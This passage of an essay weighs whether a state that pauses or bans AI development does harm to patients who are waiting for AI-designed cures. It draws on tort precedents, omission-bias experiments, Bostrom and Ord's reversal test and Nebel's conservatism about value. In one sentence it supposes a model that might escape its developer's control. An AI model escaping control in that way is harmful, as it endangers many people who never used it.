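|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone name the people at risk? | Yes | No | Yes, in many cases | Some of the patients, but not those the treatment would save |
| How soon did they need help? | Within minutes | Within about 20 minutes | Often within months | During the year's delay |
| Did the means of help exist? | Yes, rescuers were ready | Yes, Kendall was warning drivers | The drugs existed, but might not work | No, the model might never yield a treatment |
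| Whom could the help endanger? | Mainly the rescuers | Mainly Kendall | Mainly the patient | People around the world |

Tindall's widow lost her case, but not because Kendall couldn't have named the drivers he was protecting. So being unable to identify the patients isn't a good reason to dismiss their complaint about a ban. A better reason for caution is that the treatment doesn't exist yet.

Drug approval is the closest of these precedents, because regulators hold back something that might save lives until they know more about it. But the comparison is weakest on who bears the risk, the point that matters most to Flanigan. A patient who takes an experimental drug mainly endangers himself, whereas a dangerous model threatens people who haven't consented. Even Flanigan's argument allows restrictions on antibiotics, since careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

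Some AI rules therefore resemble drug approval more than others. If a state forbids a dying patient to consult a finished model that only recommends treatments, most of the risk falls on the patient, and Flanigan's objection applies almost fully. If the state forbids a company to train a model that might escape the company's control, the people at risk include many who will never use the model. One model could raise both concerns, so a state might allow hospitals to use a restricted version while forbidding a general release.

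### What liability says about morality

The judgments give some support to the idea that blocking a rescue differs morally from declining to attempt one. American judges reached this view in the drowning case, and British judges reached a similar one more than 30 years later. But the Restatement of 1934 made an exception for people with a legal privilege to prevent aid, and a legislature that passes a valid law usually has authority to prevent what it forbids. Liability then depends both on whether the state had the power to act and on how its action led to the deaths.

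Immunities also keep judges from deciding whether officials did harm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lewis v. United States* describes a claim that the Coast Guard should have given a man oxygen during a rescue. The district court dismissed it because the law leaves such decisions to the Coast Guard's discretion. In another case, the Coast Guard removed a captain from his ship while he was trying to save it. A First Circuit judge argued in a separate opinion that the same immunity shouldn't apply, because the officers had no authority to remove him.

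Standards of proof are another reason legal liability can differ from moral responsibility. A person who sues for a death usually has to show that the defendant's conduct probably caused it. No one could show that forbidding the run probably caused a particular patient's death, since the run would probably have failed anyway. Every claim might therefore fail, even though more people would be expected to die under the ban.

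Rehnquist noted that Wisconsin could pass a law making its officials liable for failures like those in Joshua's case. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets many patients with life-threatening illnesses seek, without the FDA's permission, drugs that have passed the first phase of trials. The act didn't change whether the FDA's earlier refusals had killed anyone.

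## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Psychologists have found that people's moral judgements can shift when nothing important about a case has changed. Perhaps we call a ban on AI development "killing" only because of how someone described it, or because it disrupts the pace of progress we are used to. If so, the distinction between doing and allowing harm shouldn't count for much in the debate over slowing AI.

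### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 people chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. As Bostrom and Ord report in *The Reversal Test* (2006), 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people faced the same choice in different words. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

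Both groups were choosing between ways of fighting a disease, neither of which harmed anyone, so the experiment doesn't directly test the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Philosophers such as Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong use it to attack the distinction indirectly, arguing that we object to doing harm only because we see it as a loss. Kamm set out to answer this argument. Training doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of wording. In another study that Bostrom and Ord cite, doctors as well as patients changed their preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when researchers gave them death rates instead of survival rates.

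Kamm's antivenom case, in which everyone stands to lose their life, answers this attack well. But it leaves open the simpler suspicion that people are just biased against harmful acts.

### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron looked for such a bias. In one of their stories, John is about to play a tennis match against Ivan, a much better player who is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. At dinner the night before, John plans to make Ivan ill by recommending the dressing. In one ending, he recommends it. In the other, Ivan orders it before John can speak, and John keeps quiet. About a third of the participants thought John behaved worse when he made the recommendation.

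In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people, who again judged the harmful act more harshly on average. In 2022 Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples from similar studies. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. The researchers also found some signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

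Psychologists call this tendency omission bias, but it is a bias only if the doctrine of doing and allowing is false. The experiments show that many people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but not that these people are wrong to do so. A defender of the doctrine also doesn't have to agree with the people who condemned John more for speaking. John has no justification in either ending, so Quinn could give the same reply that he gave to Rachels about the two cousins.

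A case in which one person bears both risks is a better test. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to suppose that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill the child. Most people would vaccinate only if the vaccine's risk was well below the flu's, even though refusing a vaccine half as dangerous as the flu leaves the child in more danger. Quinn's argument does little to justify refusing, because he wanted to stop people from sacrificing someone else for their own benefit, and here the vaccine endangers the same child it protects.

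A regulator would make the same mistake if it kept an AI-designed drug from a consenting patient merely because the drug might kill him, when his disease was much more likely to. Stopping a training run that endangers other people isn't the same mistake.

### When people say "killed"

Some experiments test how people choose between the language of doing and allowing. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2008) described a doctor who disconnects an unconscious, dying homeless man from a respirator, either because he wants to let the man die with dignity or because he thinks the man is a waste of his time. People were more inclined to say that the doctor ended the man's life, rather than allowed it to end, when his reason was contemptible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cushman and colleagues don't regard this as a special problem for the distinction between doing and allowing,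 because moral disapproval also affects whether people say that somebody caused an outcome or acted intentionally.

This finding is a problem for anyone who uses popular opinion as evidence about a ban. People who already think a ban is foolish or corrupt will be more likely to say that it kills patients, so they can't cite the "killing" as an independent reason against it. The finding also supports Rickless's suspicion that malice distorts our view of the enemy who pulls away the net.

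In 2020 David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues gave stories about dying patients to 184 medical students and professionals and 122 other people. Respondents tended to say that the doctor ended the patient's life if the patient had wanted to live, but that the illness caused the death and the doctor allowed it if the patient had wanted to die. This was true whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection. Barnett's opponent assumed that most people, asked what killed a sick person, would name the illness. These results suggest that the answer depends partly on what the patient wanted, and patients waiting for a cure want to live. But a doctor has duties that a legislator doesn't, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to a ban.

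Experiments by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) seem more favourable to philosophers who want a third category. Participants distinguished enabling harm from both doing and allowing it, and also treated it differently when deciding who should compensate the victim. This is some evidence against theories that count every removal of a barrier as either doing or allowing harm, if those theories are meant to capture ordinary thinking. It is weaker evidence about morality, because if disapproval can change which word people choose, a category may be widely used without marking a real moral difference.

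Colombo suggests that when the answer varies with the wording or the audience, the case is often under-described, and that we should look for the detail people disagree about. The forbidden run is almost certainly such a case, and the disputed detail is often whether the patients had any claim to the treatment.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias could distort judgements about AI even among people who never mention killing. Bostrom and Ord define it as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep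 it and 5.8% wanted the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups already had the service that suited them best.

The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to lower it. Most people will say no, so they must think intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. But most levels of most things are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if our level of intelligence were one. Anyone who thinks it is one has the burden of explaining why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present level.

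Philosophers have mostly used the test on proposals to enhance human beings, and published applications to the pace of AI seem rare, if any exist. But the test is easy to apply there. Anyone who thinks slower progress would be worse must say whether faster progress would be better, and the reverse question applies to anyone who thinks faster progress would be worse.

Many participants in the dispute can easily answer the reversal test. Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI, can say that faster would be better, and supporters of a pause can say that slower would be. Neither side is defending the present pace, so the test gives no reason to suspect either of status quo bias. The test is harder for a less conspicuous group, such as a legislator who opposes both a pause and a public programme to speed AI up. She needs to explain why the present pace is about right.

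That pace depends on the supply of chips and electricity, how much investors will spend, and what each company fears its rivals will do. None of these properly reflects the interests of patients waiting for a cure or strangers who might die in an accident. The essay *What happens after we stop AI*, by a supporter of a pause, objects to letting competitive pressure set how fast developers work. Someone who wanted faster progress could make the same objection, since companies can't charge for most of the good that an earlier cure would do.

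Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence give another reason to doubt that the present pace is best. The best launch date depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The longest delays are worthwhile when research progress is fairly slow but still useful. If progress is very quick, there is no need to wait long, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development too, the best launch date is often earlier than the default date, and sometimes later. Investors and chipmakers are very unlikely to have arrived at the best date by accident.

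But the test is less powerful when a proposed change is large. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. So it isn't suspicious to oppose both a ten-year pause and a programme that would bring superintelligence ten years sooner, because the best date could easily lie within those 20 years. Someone who opposes both a month's delay and a month's acceleration needs a stronger justification.

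The best pace can also differ between stages of AI development. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to hurry until a system capable of superintelligence exists and then pause before launching it. Someone who holds this view could reject both a general slowdown and a general acceleration without thinking the present pace is right at any stage.

### Reasons for leaving the pace alone

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason that might justify keeping things as they are. They think all four fail in the case of intelligence, but they don't claim that such reasons always fail.

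The first reason the status quo might be best is adaptation. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one, because evolution would have removed a worse one. Nothing comparable has tested the pace of AI, which is recent and changes from year to year. Competition selects for companies that attract customers and money, not for a pace that is good for everyone. Bostrom and Ord similarly point out that evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

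Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends the bias itself on similar grounds, suggesting that our innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Caution about new things may well have kept our ancestors alive, but that instinct is too general to settle whether AI should move at this year's speed or at half of it. It may even make a pause seem dangerous to someone used to rapid progress, because the pause would be the new thing.

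Transition costs are a more promising reason for keeping the present pace. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch, because switching would be so expensive. A pause in AI would leave costly computers idle and scatter research teams. An acceleration would require new power stations and give workers less time to retrain. These drawbacks are real, but they don't obviously balance at the present pace. The need for retraining is a reason to slow down as well as not to speed up, since workers would find a slower change easier still.

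Status quo bias itself creates a transition cost, because a pause that has lasted a few years becomes the status quo, and lifting it may then look reckless even if the original danger has gone. Someone who would welcome a one-year pause may therefore oppose it because they expect it to last ten. This is a legitimate answer to the reversal test if they have evidence for the prediction. It is also a reason to give a pause an expiry date, so that it ends unless people act to extend it.

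Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about the results of a change doesn't by itself favour the status quo, because the change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, after allowing for how likely each is. With AI, keeping the present pace of development also doesn't keep the present level of danger, because at that pace next year's models will be able to do things that nobody has yet tested.

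Someone who defends the present pace of AI development on grounds of risk has to believe that both a faster and a slower pace would be more dangerous. They might think that a faster pace leaves too little time for safety work, while a slower one drives development into secret programmes or gives the lead to careless companies. This view is coherent, and it answers the reversal test better than an appeal to adaptation does. But it holds only if the facts about rivals and secret programmes make a pace close to today's safer than, say, one 20% slower.

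Bostrom and Ord's last reason is the person-affecting view, held by some philosophers, that we should benefit people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, and have no general reason to create happier people in place of them. If so, the fact that enhanced people would lead better lives might be no reason to create them. For AI, whatever weight this view deserves, it is a reason to choose a pace by asking whom it would benefit, rather than to accept the current one. Bostrom considers only existing people in his paper, and finds that giving extra weight to the worst off brings the best launch date forward. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view.

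### Nebel's defence of the status quo

Bostrom and Ord leave out one reason to prefer the status quo, which Nebel (2015) gives in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as lovable, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. Nebel thinks the same can be true of works of art, cultures and institutions. A person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might be trying to preserve a valuable way of life that either change would damage.

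He calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve something may be weaker than the reasons to change it. The principle also doesn't apply to everything that happens to exist. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost or danger. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because Britons drive on it now. The rate at which AI improves seems more like a side of the road than like a child or a culture, because nobody cherishes it for its own sake.

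Cohen's principle applies to things that AI might replace, such as crafts, professions and the habit of reading what other people have written, which gives us some reason to prefer slower change. But living people are also valuable and irreplaceable, and Nebel includes them among the things we have reason to preserve. A healthier person born later does not make up for a patient who dies during a delay. An accident that killed 100 million people would destroy far more of what we have reason to preserve than the loss of a profession would. Both sides of the dispute can therefore appeal to the principle, and it gives no special support to the present pace.

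The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle just turns status quo bias into a theory. The objection has some force. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap, and about 90% kept what they had. If people become attached to a mug so quickly, their attachment to existing institutions may not be good evidence of those institutions' value. Nebel can reply that his principle covers only things that are valuable for their own sake, which excludes mugs. The objection is also weak when applied to people, since hardly anyone thinks it is a bias to deny that Job's second family makes up for the deaths of the first.

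### A shortage of chips

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, is meant to allow for all four of their reasons at once. They imagine that a poison has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would presumably also have been good to raise it by the same amount before the poison arrived.

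For AI, suppose an earthquake wrecks several chip factories and the resulting shortage sets progress back three years. A government could make up the lost time by paying for more efficient ways to train models. On the invented figures, a three-year delay leads to 30,000 expected deaths among patients. If safety work continues during the shortage, the first year of that work prevents 10,000 expected deaths from accidents. The shortage therefore leads to 20,000 more expected deaths than no delay, so it would be worth paying a good deal to undo the delay.

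Somebody who opposes a three-year pause because patients would die should be willing to pay to undo the shortage. Somebody who wants a three-year pause for safety should welcome the shortage and oppose the payment. Both positions are consistent, but a person who campaigns against the pause and wouldn't spend anything to undo the shortage seems to treat whatever happens without government involvement as acceptable.

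Now suppose the government pays, the new methods make up the three years, and then the factories reopen. The methods still work, so powerful AI will now arrive three years earlier than anyone had planned before the earthquake. If the government shouldn't hold developers back to restore the original date, there is a strong case that it should have paid for the methods even if there had been no earthquake.

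This second step is less decisive here than in the poison case. Putting poison in the water has no benefit, whereas developers could use three extra years to make their models safer. A person could reasonably support both the payment during the shortage and a delay afterwards, but they would have to give a reason to believe that the original date left about the right amount of time for safety work.

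The test also works in the other direction. Suppose researchers find a shortcut that will bring powerful AI three years sooner, and a state introduces safety reviews that take exactly the time saved. If the shortcut later fails, the reviews will delay AI by three years compared with the original plan. A person who would still keep the reviews should probably have supported them before anyone found the shortcut.

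Both versions assume that a delay has the same results whatever causes it, which may be false. A worldwide chip shortage slows careless developers along with careful ones, while a national ban leaves foreign laboratories free to continue. A shortage might also leave safety researchers without the computers they need. So a person could welcome the shortage and oppose the ban, or the reverse, without being biased.

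They could also distinguish the two by who would be responsible for the deaths. Nobody does harm when an earthquake destroys a factory, and a government that declines to pay for a remedy only allows the patients to die. But a government that bans the work for three years may be harming them. Someone who thinks the ban needs a much stronger justification than the refusal to pay is applying the doctrine of doing and allowing rather than showing status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord accept that their two scenarios may differ in this way. They designed their tests for claims about consequences and left open whether some acts are wrong despite having good consequences.

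The reversal tests can therefore help show whether a three-year delay would be good or bad, but not who does harm. A bad delay would be equally bad for the patients whether an earthquake, a cautious developer or a state caused it. Even if the delay would be good, a state might still harm the patients by imposing it.

Nebel complicates this separation slightly by arguing that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Two deaths are worse than one, but Nebel finds it plausible that leaving your mother her lifebuoy leads to the better outcome overall, because you act rightly. If he is right, a delay that wrongs the patients is worse, even as an outcome, than an equally long delay that wrongs nobody. But we would have to know whether a ban wrongs the patients before we could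 count that against it, and we can't learn this by asking whether a faster pace would be better.
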